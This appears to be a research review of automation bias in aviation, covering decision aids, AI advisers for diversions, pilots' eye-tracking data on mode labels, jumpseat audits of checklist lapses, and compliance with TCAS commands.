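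The stall rates probably wouldn't stay constant if the aid became more accurate. Pilots would trust it more, so they might act on good information sooner and check less for bad information. Less checking couldn't raise the threshold much, because pilots already stalled nearly nine times out of ten when the aid was wrong. If they stalled every time the aid was wrong, it would have to be right 85 percent of the time. If greater trust halved the stall rate with accurate information, the threshold would fall to 74 percent.

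The unaided rate may also be too low for a fair comparison. The unaided figures of 20.56 and 30.00 percent match 37 and 54 out of 180, the total if nine pilots each flew 20 approaches, including those without ice. The rates with the aid fit 16 approaches per pilot better, which is the number with ice. If the aided rates cover only approaches with ice, and no unaided pilot stalled without ice, the comparable unaided stall rate is 37.5 percent. The aid would then need to be right more than about 73 percent of the time to reduce stalls, and one that was right 70 percent of the time would be only slightly worse than none.

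The calculation treats every stall as equally serious. It is also based on pilots who met ice on most of their approaches and were probably expecting it. Pilots who rarely meet serious icing might gain more from an accurate aid, but they might also be less prepared to recognise when the aid is wrong.

### Showing how confident the computer is

A pilot can't tell from an average accuracy of 70 percent whether the current advice is right. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether more specific information would help. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 simulated approaches with a decision aid for icing. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other group also had a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own assessment.

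McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots who received updated confidence information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. These pilots also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. Reversing matters in icing because a pilot who has mistakenly pushed the nose down in a tailplane stall may still have time to pull back.

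A display of the computer's confidence in its advice can help pilots focus their checks on the advice most likely to be wrong. The "Verify" prompt that made no difference to the students in Skitka's study was constant, so it couldn't guide them in this way.

McGuirl and Sarter did not replicate the earlier difference between status and command displays. This weakens the case for preferring status displays, which rested on groups of only nine pilots, but it doesn't prove that the two displays are equally safe. Confidence information now has better support as a safeguard, although that support also comes from a single experiment.

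The safeguard works only if the computer's confidence falls when its advice is likely to be wrong. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Recommendations* that AI models can be wrong with high confidence. A route planner that treats a forecast as certain, like the one in Layton and colleagues' experiment, has no basis for warning pilots that the forecast might change.

Pilots may also object to judging a computer's reliability during an emergency. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, a preliminary study of two prototype aids for choosing an airport, pilots refused to adjust their trust in the middle of one and wanted a guarantee that the system was trustworthy. Designers can't honestly guarantee that for a system that relies on uncertain forecasts.

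### Assistants based on AI

Pilots do sometimes reject a computer's instructions. Mosier and colleagues describe Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 that lost an engine after taking off from Singapore in 2010. Debris damaged many other systems, and the aircraft's alerting system produced a long series of instructions. It often directed the crew to repeat the same actions, even as a fuel leak made the aircraft more and more unbalanced. The crew eventually set the instructions aside, worked out what was still usable, and landed safely. However, they had more than 90 minutes and plenty of evidence that the instructions weren't solving the problem.

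Zhang and colleagues studied AI support for diversions, in which a crew must land somewhere other than the planned destination. They tested four versions of an aid with 32 professional pilots. One recommended up to three airports after an emergency began, and pilots could see and change the criteria behind its ranking. The second, called continuous support, highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, during normal flight and adjusted these hints if an emergency occurred. It made no recommendations. The third combined the two, and the fourth was a baseline without AI.

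Airlines teach pilots to gather facts, list the options and weigh the risks before choosing, and continuous support follows that order. A recommendation encourages pilots to start with the answer and reason backwards. Zhang and colleagues expected continuous support to reduce overreliance but slow pilots down, and the combined version to reduce overreliance without slowing them.

Zhang and colleagues found that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and that pilots accepted it better. Combined with recommendations, it also led to faster decisions, but the pilots' forward reasoning could still be interrupted. The experiment did address wrong or incomplete advice, because one of its outcomes was overreliance, which means relying on AI when doing so is a disadvantage. However, the main findings they list don't include a reduction in overreliance. The experiment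 is therefore evidence that continuous support helps pilots think and decide, but not yet that it protects them against bad advice.

Ternus (2024), a thesis at the German Aerospace Center, tested an advisory system with 18 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. It measured usability and trust, but not whether pilots rejected wrong advice. The pilots were willing to use the system and rated it as easy to use. Giving one group more detailed explanations made no significant difference to how trustworthy they found the system overall, but it affected whether they felt they had enough information to judge. Higher trust wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, because explanations can lead even experts to trust an AI blindly, as Zhang and colleagues note.

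*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to guide pilots through preflight tasks in virtual reality, adjusting the guidance to each pilot's mental workload. Eight pilots tried the adaptive guidance, randomly chosen guidance and a baseline condition. The comparison was designed to test whether adapting the guidance helped manage workload, not whether pilots would catch wrong instructions.

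*LeRAAT* (2025) presents a language-model adviser for a flight simulator. The adviser uses flight data and aircraft documentation, and could, for example, suggest an alternate airport that suits the weather and the aircraft's failed systems. An initial evaluation with professional pilots explored whether its recommendations were relevant. A recommendation can be relevant to an emergency and still be wrong, but the evaluation's stated aims did not include testing whether pilots would resist wrong advice.

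The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also relies on systems without AI for its evidence that people in aviation follow incorrect advice or miss problems the automation doesn't flag. Its evidence of automation bias with AI comes from other kinds of work, including medical diagnosis. Doctors' errors with AI give some reason for concern about pilots, but an airline crew may have only minutes to find a mistake and has different information to check the advice against.

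## Where do pilots look when the automation is flying?

Pilots look mostly at the flight instruments and the map, and only briefly at the mode annunciations, the labels that show what the automation is doing. In the most complete study, Boeing 747 pilots spent 2.5 percent of their time on these labels. Looking more often might not have helped them much. When the researchers displayed a label that made no sense at that point in the flight, at least half of the pilots looked at it, and almost none noticed anything wrong.

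### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker uses cameras, fixed in the cockpit or mounted on glasses, to work out where a pilot is looking. People take in visual information during fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot, but not during the rapid jumps between them. Researchers divide the cockpit into areas, such as the airspeed scale or the map, and add up how long each pilot looks at each one. Sarter (2024) reviewed eye-tracking research for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*.

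Researchers usually report where pilots look as a percentage of time, which doesn't show when they looked. A pilot who spends six seconds of every minute on the airspeed scores 10 percent, whether he takes twelve short glances or one long look followed by 54 seconds without looking at it. Some researchers therefore also measure the gaps between looks, or check whether the pilot looked soon after a particular event.

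The eye tracker also has to be precise, because the mode labels are small and share the primary flight display with the attitude, airspeed and altitude. A less precise tracker can show that a pilot looked at this display but not whether the pilot looked at the labels.

### A mode change that can prevent a descent

Vertical navigation, or VNAV, lets the flight management system (FMS) control climbs and descents. It has several submodes. On a Boeing 747-400 in cruise, the label VNAV PTH (for "path") means the aircraft can start down automatically at the top of descent, a point the FMS has calculated.

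Suppose a controller assigns a new cruise altitude and the pilot enters it in the FMS. The pilot has asked only for a new altitude, but the automation also changes submode, and the label changes to VNAV ALT (for "altitude"). A box surrounds the new label for ten seconds, but no alert sounds. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, call this an indirect mode change, because the system acts on its own interpretation of what the pilot entered.

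Once the aircraft is level at its new altitude, it flies the same way in VNAV ALT as in VNAV PTH. The altimeter, airspeed and map all look normal, so a pilot who checks only the raw data will find nothing wrong. But in VNAV ALT the aircraft won't start down by itself, so it will fly level past the top of descent unless the pilot restores VNAV PTH. At 7.5 nautical miles a minute, an aircraft that should lose 1,000 feet every three miles will be 2,500 feet too high one minute past that point. The crew must then descend more steeply or tell the controller that they can't meet an altitude limit.

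Woods and Sarter drew on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports to describe how automation surprises crews. They found that crews usually realize they have misunderstood the automation from what the aircraft does, not from the displays, which may leave them little time to recover. They paraphrased one pilot's complaint as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." They considered surprises most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the pilot doesn't fully understand it, and the displays give little indication of what it will do next.

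Training was part of the problem. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught some basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on airline flights. Mumaw (2000), in the Boeing presentation *What's it doing now?*, explains that this is difficult because pilots on the line have no teacher, get too little feedback about what the system is doing, and are using a system so complex that its behaviour may seem inconsistent.

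### Twenty pilots between San Francisco and Los Angeles

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) studied what pilots looked at and what they understood. The participants were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400. Each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator, using real airline checklists and procedures. A member of the research team acted as the other pilot. Afterwards, the researchers tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation.

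Several events made the pilots reconfigure the automation. The controller changed the runway and the departure altitude, directed the aircraft off its programmed route, and later asked for a lower speed. On the approach, the glide slope indication disappeared. The researchers replaced a correct mode label with an inappropriate one three times, without changing how the aircraft flew. Finally, they revised the cruise altitude, which triggered the change to VNAV ALT.

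| Event | Pilots who looked at the label | Pilots who noticed or corrected the problem |
|---|---|---|
| False pitch mode in the climb | 10 to 12 of 20 | None |
| False pitch mode early in the descent | 10 to 12 of 20 | 1 |
| False autothrottle mode later in the descent | 10 to 12 of 20 | None |
| Change to VNAV ALT in cruise | 9 of the 16 who did not correct it | 4 of 20 |

The pilots spent 31 percent of their time on the primary flight display and 25 percent on the map. On the primary flight display, they looked mostly at airspeed, attitude, altitude and vertical speed. They looked outside only 3 percent of the time until the final approach, when this rose to 12 percent.

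The 2.5 percent of their time that the pilots spent on the mode labels doesn't necessarily mean they neglected them, because a label takes very little time to read. Their glances at the labels averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other parts of the display. Over an hour, 2.5 percent is 90 seconds, or about 225 glances, which is one every 16 seconds on average. The glances were probably not evenly spaced, so a pilot could still have gone much longer without looking.

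The false labels are a weaker test than they seem, because the aircraft was still doing what the pilots wanted. Pilots who relied on the raw data had no reason to worry, and missing the label did no harm. The results still show that a pilot can look at a mode label without noticing that it is out of place.

Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend because of the change to VNAV ALT were surprised and did not understand why. Nine had looked at the label. They may have seen "VNAV" and ignored the rest, or read the whole label without knowing what it meant. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens concluded that gaps in pilots' understanding of complex modes contributed to the problems, along with displays that made the automation hard to follow.

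This makes it hard to say how many of the 16 pilots showed automation bias. A pilot who never checked because they assumed the automation would start the descent made an omission error. But if a pilot read the label and didn't know what VNAV ALT does, the problem was a lack of knowledge, which more frequent checks wouldn't have fixed. The pilots also had no independent colleague to correct them. They flew the trips no later than early 2000, and crews trained since then might do better.

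### How often do crews check mode changes?

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) recorded where both pilots looked during twelve simulated Boeing 737 flights from Amsterdam to London. There were 418 mode changes, about 35 per flight. Pilots directly caused 247 of them and the automation made the other 171. Pilots were no more likely to check one kind than the other.

Sarter reports that about 40 percent of the changes were never visually verified. This seems to be an average for the two roles, since the pilots flying looked at 56 percent of the changes and the pilots monitoring looked at 65 percent. It can't be the share that both pilots missed, which could be at most 35 percent. If the two pilots looked independently, both would have missed about 15 percent (0.44 × 0.35).

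Björklund and colleagues also studied call-outs, in which a pilot reads a new mode aloud. If both pilots called out every change they saw, each would learn of changes that only the other had seen. On the same assumption, both would then know of about 85 percent of the changes. But neither pilot can call out a change that both have missed, and a pilot can read "VNAV ALT" aloud without knowing what the aircraft will do.

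Other studies differ on how much time pilots spend looking at mode labels. Huettig and colleagues (1999) found that pilots flying an Airbus A340 simulator spent 4.7 percent of their time on them, but tested only a few crews. Dill and Young (2015) studied ten crews on approaches that included bad weather, equipment failures and unexpected instructions. The pilot flying looked at the labels every 9.5 seconds and the pilot monitoring every 4.1 seconds. Crews probably check modes more often on a difficult approach than on an ordinary trip, so neither interval represents a whole flight.

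Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues, in *Effects of the automation level on gaze behavior*, varied the automation more systematically. Twenty Airbus A320 pilots flew approaches by hand with the flight director and autothrust (the Airbus autothrottle), with the flight director alone, and with neither. Without autothrust, the pilot flying looked more at the airspeed and engine displays. When the flight director was also off, the pilot flying looked less at the attitude display and more at the indications of how far the aircraft was from its path.

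These pilots seem to have looked at whatever they needed to fly. Mercier and colleagues worry that a pilot who follows the flight director pays less direct attention to the flight path and may be slow to recognise bad guidance. But they also found that workload fell as automation increased, and 5 of the 20 pilots had to abandon the approach when they had neither aid. The pilot monitoring, who controlled nothing, looked at the same things at all three levels of automation. The autopilot was always off, however, and Jarvis found that both pilots changed where they looked when it was on.

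Experience may also affect how pilots adjust their scanning after switching off the autopilot. In *Pilots' visual scanning behaviors during an instrument landing system approach*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found that less expert pilots then looked at the airspeed more often than experts did but spent less time on it.

### How much monitoring is enough?

Accident studies often blame inadequate monitoring. Mercier and colleagues, for example, cite a 1994 US National Transportation Safety Board study for the claim that inadequate monitoring played a part in 80 percent of major US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990. According to its title, that study reviewed accidents that involved the flight crew, so the figure shouldn't be applied to all accidents. Hindsight also makes it easier to blame the crew, because investigators, unlike the pilots, know which display mattered.

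Moray and Inagaki argue that rarely checking a very reliable system can be the best policy. A pilot who watches one display has less time for everything else. To call a pilot complacent, we need a standard for how often he should have looked and evidence that he looked less often.

A simple model shows what such a standard would involve. Suppose a fault occurs *f* times an hour on average, and the pilot checks for it every *T* hours. Each check costs *c*, because it takes attention from other tasks, and an unnoticed fault does *h* of harm per hour. A fault will last half the interval between checks on average, so the cost per hour is:

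*c*/*T* + *fhT*/2

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*fh*). The pilot should therefore check a tenth as often if faults become 100 times rarer, and ten times as often if they become 100 times more harmful. Moray and Inagaki are right that pilots should look less at a more reliable system, but reliability alone doesn't justify rarely checking a system when a fault could be disastrous. This supports Mosier and colleagues' reply to the same objection.

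Nobody has good values for *c* and *h* in a cockpit, so Wickens's SEEV model is a more practical starting point. It predicts where people look from how noticeable a display is (salience), how hard it is to look at (effort), how often they expect it to change (expectancy), and how much the information matters (value). Ideally, expectancy and value would decide where a pilot looks. If a pilot overlooks an important label because it is faint or awkwardly placed, improving the display makes more sense than calling the pilot complacent.

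The pilots on the Los Angeles trip looked at the airspeed about 15 percent of the time in the climb and 27 percent in the descent. This shift is some evidence that they weren't generally inattentive, although it doesn't show that they looked often enough.

Mode labels change often even when nothing has failed, which complicates the argument about reliability. Pilots expect most of these changes, so they usually learn little by checking, but they can't tell which label is unexpected without looking.

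The timing of a check can also matter more than the number of checks. VNAV ALT does no harm until the top of descent, so one look shortly before that point is more useful than dozens earlier in the cruise. Looking takes almost no effort, and pilots know when to do it. By this standard, the seven pilots who neither corrected VNAV ALT nor looked at it monitored poorly, even if their overall scan was sensible. The nine who looked and did nothing may have monitored often enough and failed for another reason.

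### Why looking doesn't prove noticing

Diez and colleagues (2001) interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots during simulated flights and asked what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed, engine power and position well, but did much worse on the mode labels. They could often say that some mode was engaged, but not which one. They had tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the indications they remembered. With only five pilots, the finding is tentative, but it suggests a very quick glance may not be enough to take in a label.

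People also tend to see what they expect. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment in which nearly half of the viewers following the action in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. A pilot who expects the usual label could miss a different one in the same way. Pilots may also be thinking about something else, as Casner and Schooler found when they asked pilots what was on their minds, or listening to the radio while looking at a display.

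Pilots can also pick up movement in their peripheral vision, such as an airspeed scale changing quickly, so a missing fixation doesn't prove that a pilot was unaware. Peripheral vision is less likely to help with a mode label, which the pilot has to read.

Where a pilot looks can still affect how soon a crew finds a fault. Van Dijk and colleagues (2011) gave six Airbus crews a fault in which the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings slowly diverged. Crews who looked longer at the other pilot's display found the fault sooner. It was almost impossible to find without comparing the two readings.

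Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence. The pilot's actions are the most convincing evidence, since a pilot who restores VNAV PTH in time has probably both seen and understood the label. Researchers can also listen to what the crew say to each other, hide a display and ask what it showed, or test what the pilot knows about each mode. Together, these methods can help tell apart a pilot who never looked and one who looked but didn't understand.

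### Training pilots to ask what they need to know

In *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (2021), Billman, Mumaw and colleagues tested a one-hour course for NASA. The course taught pilots to decide what they most needed to know about the flight, find that information, work out whether anyone had to act, and tell the other pilot, rather than to scan the instruments in a fixed order. The pilots also watched a video of another pilot and discussed how to monitor better.

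Nineteen Boeing 737 first officers flew two simulated arrivals before the course and two after it, always as the pilot monitoring. The captain was secretly working with the researchers and made deliberate mistakes. The four arrivals contained 15 challenges, and the researchers scored each response from 1 (bad) to 4 (ideal).

The pilots had the most trouble when the captain stayed in vertical navigation (VNAV) mode although another mode was needed. Only 5 of the 16 with a usable score handled this well. Twelve of the 19 dealt successfully with a false glide slope signal. When the captain asked for more flap while the aircraft was flying too fast, 8 of the 19 failed, typically by moving the lever immediately. These eight followed a wrong instruction from a person, so this kind of error isn't limited to automation.

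The average score rose from 2.80 before the course to 3.23 after it. Thirteen pilots improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. The overall improvement was statistically significant, but no comparison group flew both sessions without the course. Practice in the simulator may have helped, and the pilots may have learned in the first session that this captain needed monitoring.

Half of the pilots flew the Washington arrivals before the course and the Las Vegas arrivals after it, and the others did the reverse. Comparing the scores for the same arrivals gives mixed results.

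| Arrivals | Average score of pilots who flew them before the course | Average score of pilots who flew them after the course |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Dulles | 2.51 | 3.28 |
| Las Vegas | 3.17 | 3.19 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the Washington arrivals. Their challenges seem to have been harder, which left more room for improvement, but the two columns also cover different pilots. The group that flew Las Vegas first may have been better at monitoring. Billman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the effect of training between the two groups, but with nine or ten pilots in each, they could easily have missed one.

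Pilots who scored worst at first tended to improve most. People who do unusually badly once often do better the next time anyway, so this doesn't show that the course suited those pilots best. All the pilots flew again shortly after the course, so nobody knows how long any benefit would last.

Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, analysed the eye movements of 17 of the pilots. On the final approach, the pilots spent 41 percent of their time looking at the primary flight display with the flight director on and 49 percent with it off. Instructors at the airline had expected the flight director to draw the monitoring pilot's attention to that display. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it does not support the idea that switching off the flight director makes pilots look around more.

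Zaal and colleagues also examined four of the challenges closely. Pilots who succeeded seemed to concentrate on whichever display was most useful, such as the map when they had to meet an altitude limit. Those who failed divided their attention in much the same way each time. The researchers did not test this pattern statistically, and some of the percentages cover only a few seconds. For example, a pilot who moved the flap lever immediately ended the challenge before looking at much.

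An initial analysis found no difference in where pilots looked before and after the course, even though their scores had improved. They may have made better use of what they saw, or become more willing to question the captain. The eye tracker could also have missed a real change, because the researchers did not calibrate it for each pilot and recorded only which display a pilot was looking at. A pilot who began reading the mode labels instead of glancing past them would still have been recorded as looking at the primary flight display.

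## How well do crews monitor on ordinary airline flights?

On ordinary flights, airline crews make most of the checks their procedures require, but they miss or rush some. An observer who rode in the cockpit on 60 flights recorded an average of nearly ten lapses per flight in monitoring and using checklists, though few had any consequence. It is hard to tell how many happened because the pilots relied on automation, since the automation seldom failed and nobody compared these flights with similar ones flown by hand.

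### What an observer records

Much of the evidence comes from Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA), in which a trained observer sits on the jumpseat, a spare seat in the cockpit, during a scheduled flight. The observer notes the crew's errors, the threats they face (such as bad weather or an awkward instruction from a controller), and how they respond. If a pilot enters the wrong altitude, for example, the observer records whether anyone caught it and whether it led to an "undesired aircraft state", such as flying at the wrong altitude.

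The FAA traces the method to 1994, when the University of Texas and Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots applied their training on real flights. At first, observers looked mainly at how well crews worked together. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*, say the first audit of threats and errors took place at Continental Airlines in 1996. They argue that what matters is how crews manage errors, since all crews make some.

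Pilots may be more careful when they know they are being observed. Auditors try to reduce this effect. Flight Safety Foundation lists voluntary participation, observers trusted by the pilots, and joint sponsorship by management and the pilots' association among LOSA's operating rules. The Air Force Safety Center, which runs a military version, records no names and forbids interviews after the flight. These rules probably help, but a pilot who knows that an observer is listening for a call-out may still be more likely to make it. If so, crews skip more checks on unobserved flights than on observed ones.

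### Sixty flights from the jumpseat

The most detailed study is Dismukes and Berman's *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010). Berman, an airline pilot and experienced LOSA observer, rode on 60 flights at three airlines, 39 of them as part of an audit. He tried to record every deviation from the airline's procedures, however minor. The researchers call these deviations rather than errors because some were sensible. For example, a pilot might delay a routine call-out to listen to a controller.

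Berman recorded 899 deviations, of which 391 were in monitoring, 194 in using checklists, and 314 in other procedures such as setting up systems and programming the automation. Each flight had between 1 and 38 deviations, with an average of 15. Someone corrected 161 of the 899, or 18 percent.

| Deviation | Number seen | Number corrected | Percent corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-out late or omitted | 211 | 12 | 6 |
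| Required verification omitted | 113 | 1 | 1 |
| Aircraft's state or position not monitored | 67 | 9 | 13 |
| Checklist item answered without looking | 43 | 7 | 16 |
| Aircraft system set up wrongly | 62 | 32 | 52 |
| FMS error | 40 | 16 | 40 |
| Mode control panel error | 18 | 14 | 78 |
| All deviations, including types not listed | 899 | 161 | 18 |

The 18 percent figure understates how well crews caught mistakes, because it includes missed call-outs, which leave the other pilot little to correct once the moment has passed. Crews more often corrected wrong settings, which stay wrong until someone changes them. Berman saw 60 deviations in operating the automation, made up of the 58 in the table and two in which a pilot spent too long looking down at the equipment. Crews corrected half of them, leaving one uncorrected for every two flights.

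Pilots may notice a deviation and still leave it uncorrected. Dismukes and Berman cite simulator research in which pilots' most common reason for not challenging an error was that they had seen it but thought it too minor to mention. The next most common reason was that they had missed it. An observer usually can't tell whether a pilot missed an error or chose not to mention it.

Captains and first officers corrected almost the same number of deviations, 64 and 65. Controllers corrected 17, and flight attendants and aircraft systems corrected two each. But when monitoring, captains caught 27.9 percent of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12.1 percent. First officers may notice fewer deviations, or may hesitate to correct a captain. If hesitation is the reason, teaching them to scan the instruments better won't solve the problem.

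Berman corrected the remaining 11 himself, because anyone on the jumpseat has to speak up about a serious hazard. His presence may also have affected which pilot flew. Pilots commonly take turns flying, but captains flew 37 of the 60 flights. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, and Dismukes and Berman suggest that some captains may have chosen to fly because someone was watching.

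### A late call, a wrong answer and a speed limit

A pilot must call "one thousand feet to go" as the aircraft approaches its assigned altitude, at about the point where a chime sounds. The most common lapse was omitting this call or making it only after the chime, which happened about 140 times. Dismukes and Berman estimate that this was about a third of the times the call was due.

The autopilot generally levelled the aircraft correctly anyway. But if the pilots have set the automation wrongly, it may not be preparing to level off, and the chime won't sound. A pilot who waits for the chime then gets no reminder when the call would be most useful. Billings described the same kind of dependence, in which a backup alert becomes the primary one. This could lead to an omission error, but a late call alone doesn't prove that the pilot was relying on the chime, because he may have been watching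 the altimeter while listening to the radio.

Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated in probably well under one percent of the opportunities to do so. There were many opportunities, since one airline's ten checklists alone contained 197 challenges and responses. The low average suggests that crews are generally skilled, but it is a poor guide to any particular check, since they missed this one about a third of the time.

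In another typical lapse, a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it. One first officer never looked up from the card to the overhead panel. A captain answered "On" about an air supply that was off, and may have looked at the switch without noticing its position. Berman used the direction of pilots' heads to judge where they were looking, which is much less precise than the eye tracking used in simulators. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes how natural such an answer can feel. A pilot glances over a panel of six switches and two rotary selectors, which all seem to be in their usual positions. When the other pilot reads out "Pressurization?", the first pilot looks at one selector and replies "Set".

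Some lapses involved the automation directly. As one aircraft climbed through 9,000 feet, the first officer accepted a controller's instruction to fly at 270 knots above 10,000 feet. The captain programmed and activated 270 knots, and the aircraft accelerated at once, although the legal limit below 10,000 feet was 250 knots. This was a programming error, not automation bias, but the first officer might have caught it by checking the entry before the captain activated it. On another flight, the crew checked each change to the flight management system before activating it. Berman saw many examples of such good practice.

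Another crew overlooked an EICAS message about the fuel configuration while they were busy planning how to avoid bad weather. This was a monitoring lapse but not an omission error, because the system did display an alert.

Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. About 89 percent had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard, and 44 led to an undesired aircraft state. Only five of those 44 were errors with the FMS or mode control panel. Some of the more worrying lapses did not depend on automation. On eight of the 60 flights, the crew continued an approach after failing to meet the airline's limits for speed, path, thrust and configuration by the required height. All eight met the limits before landing, one only at 200 feet.

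### What other observers and pilots report

Degani and Wiener (1991) had studied the use of checklists in airline operations nearly twenty years earlier. They looked at what pilots did, and also at the pressure to keep flights on time and the effects of airline mergers on checklist design. Dismukes and Berman report that Degani and Wiener found crews running several items together, failing to cross-check each other's settings, leaving checklists unfinished after interruptions, and seeing a wrongly set item as correct. Many airlines redesigned their checklists in response, and Dismukes and Berman had the impression that the designs were much better by the time of their own study. Yet Berman still saw several of the same lapses. The earlier study was qualitative, so we can't tell whether these lapses had become less frequent.

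LOSA has produced far more data, but airlines don't have to publish it. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) states that audits are voluntary and that airlines need not share the results even with the regulator. Dismukes and Berman compare their figures with one published analysis, by Klinect, Wilhelm and Helmreich (1999), of 314 flights at three airlines. Observers recorded 1.84 errors per flight, and crews caught 36 percent of them. About 85 percent of the errors had no consequence, which is similar to what Dismukes and Berman found.

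Berman's rate of 15 deviations per flight is eight times as high, at least partly because he set out to record even trivial deviations and concentrated on checklists and monitoring. Observers in a normal audit have less time to do this. The difference in what they counted may also explain part of the gap between 36 and 18 percent of deviations caught.

More recent LOSA figures come from an archive that combines audits. Klinect told Flight Safety Foundation that observers had recorded checklist errors on 26 percent of the archive's flights, mostly before departure. In Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), an industry working group reports that crews that observers rated "poor" or "marginal" at monitoring had three times as many mismanaged errors as crews rated "good" or "outstanding". This fits the idea that monitoring prevents errors from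 getting worse. But observers may well lower a crew's rating after watching them mishandle an error, so the two measures aren't independent.

Some of the lapses are deliberate. In the 1999 study, 54 percent of errors were intentional breaches of procedure. Klinect also reports that flights with more intentional breaches had more mismanaged threats and errors, although the number of threats was about the same, so harder flights probably don't explain all of the difference. A pilot may deliberately skip a check because he trusts the automation, or because he is in a hurry or thinks the procedure is pointless.

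In surveys, pilots can report automation surprises that an observer wouldn't see. The surveys behind Woods and Sarter's account of such surprises leave out any that pilots never noticed or had forgotten, and they don't show how often surprises happen per flight.

### Why do pilots miss checks?

Interruption is one cause of missed checks. During one descent, the controller cleared the crew to a new altitude. The first officer set it and read it out, but the captain was distracted by conversation and didn't verify it. Pilots also put off checklist items and later forgot them. But in many cases, Berman saw a pilot omit an item when nothing had interrupted the checklist.

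Workload probably matters too. Pilots have only a few seconds to make the "one thousand feet to go" call, often while they have other things to do. But crews on late flights made no more deviations than crews on flights that were on time, so lateness doesn't seem to explain much.

Pilots who have run the same checklist hundreds of times can answer almost automatically. They may remember setting a switch a moment ago, or confuse that memory with one from an earlier flight. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) found that 75 of 1,299 incident reports, about 6 percent, described memory failures. One pattern was "habit capture", in which a familiar routine takes over from what the person meant to do. Nowinski and colleagues attribute such errors to how memory normally works in well-practised tasks, not to a lack of expertise.

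Crews who deviated more before takeoff tended to deviate more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54), which suggests that some crews have less careful habits than others. But Berman also recorded more checklist and procedural deviations in the aircraft he knew best, which could explain some of the correlation. Pilots on their first day together made more deviations, 18.6 per flight compared with 13.9, perhaps because they were still learning how the other worked.

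Training may be partly to blame. Darby (2012), in *Drawing the Line*, quotes a safety specialist at IranAir who attributed many of the errors seen in audits to inefficient training. But observers can see an error more easily than its cause, and Dismukes and Berman call their own explanations somewhat speculative because they could not discuss the deviations with the crews.

They also point to the lack of feedback when nothing goes wrong. A pilot who handles the controls badly feels the aircraft respond at once, but one who skips a check usually sees no consequence because the setting was right anyway. His habits can then get worse without him noticing. Reliable automation makes this more likely, and so does a reliable colleague or a switch that is almost always in the right position.

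### How much is due to automation?

Berman's records give some reason to doubt that automation caused most of the lapses. Crews made 249 of the 899 deviations before takeoff, when the autopilot wasn't flying. Only 24 of the 391 monitoring deviations happened in cruise, usually the longest and quietest part of the flight, compared with 268 in climb and descent. The cruise count may understate poor monitoring, though, because crews have fewer required call-outs to miss there and an observer can't easily see that someone has stopped paying attention.

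Sixty flights are also far too few to show what crews do when the automation goes wrong. If 140 late or missing altitude calls were a third of the total due, there were about 420 occasions for the call, or seven per flight. If a wrong altitude setting survived until level-off on one in every 1,000 of these occasions, and this was unrelated to whether the call was late or missing, the two errors would coincide about once in 3,000 occasions, or once in roughly 430 flights. They would probably coincide more often, because a crew distracted enough to set the wrong altitude may also be too distracted to check it.

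## Do pilots follow collision-avoidance commands?

Airline pilots usually manoeuvre in the right direction when the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issues a resolution advisory (RA), but often too slowly or too gently. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined radar records from the busiest part of European airspace. By the more lenient of their two scoring methods, airline crews flew 59 percent of RAs correctly, responded weakly to 30 percent, made no measurable response to 6 percent and manoeuvred the wrong way in about 1 percent.

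In most of these failures, the pilots did less than the automation called for, which is the reverse of a commission error. Crews are supposed to obey a resolution advisory (RA) before they can verify it, and that is usually the right policy, even if most alerts turn out to be unnecessary.

### From a transponder reply to a command

TCAS calculates the distance to another aircraft from how long that aircraft's transponder takes to reply, and the reply contains the aircraft's altitude. From successive replies, TCAS calculates how fast the two aircraft are closing and whether the other one is climbing or descending. It does this independently of the controller and the ground radar.

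TCAS then estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Two airliners flying head-on at the same altitude, each at 450 knots, close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so at 12 miles apart they have 48 seconds left. At cruising altitudes, this is roughly when TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which highlights the other aircraft on the display and prompts the crew to look for it. The crew should not manoeuvre yet. If the aircraft are still due to pass too close, the RA follows with about 35 seconds left. Lower down, both alerts come later, and very near the ground TCAS issues no RAs.

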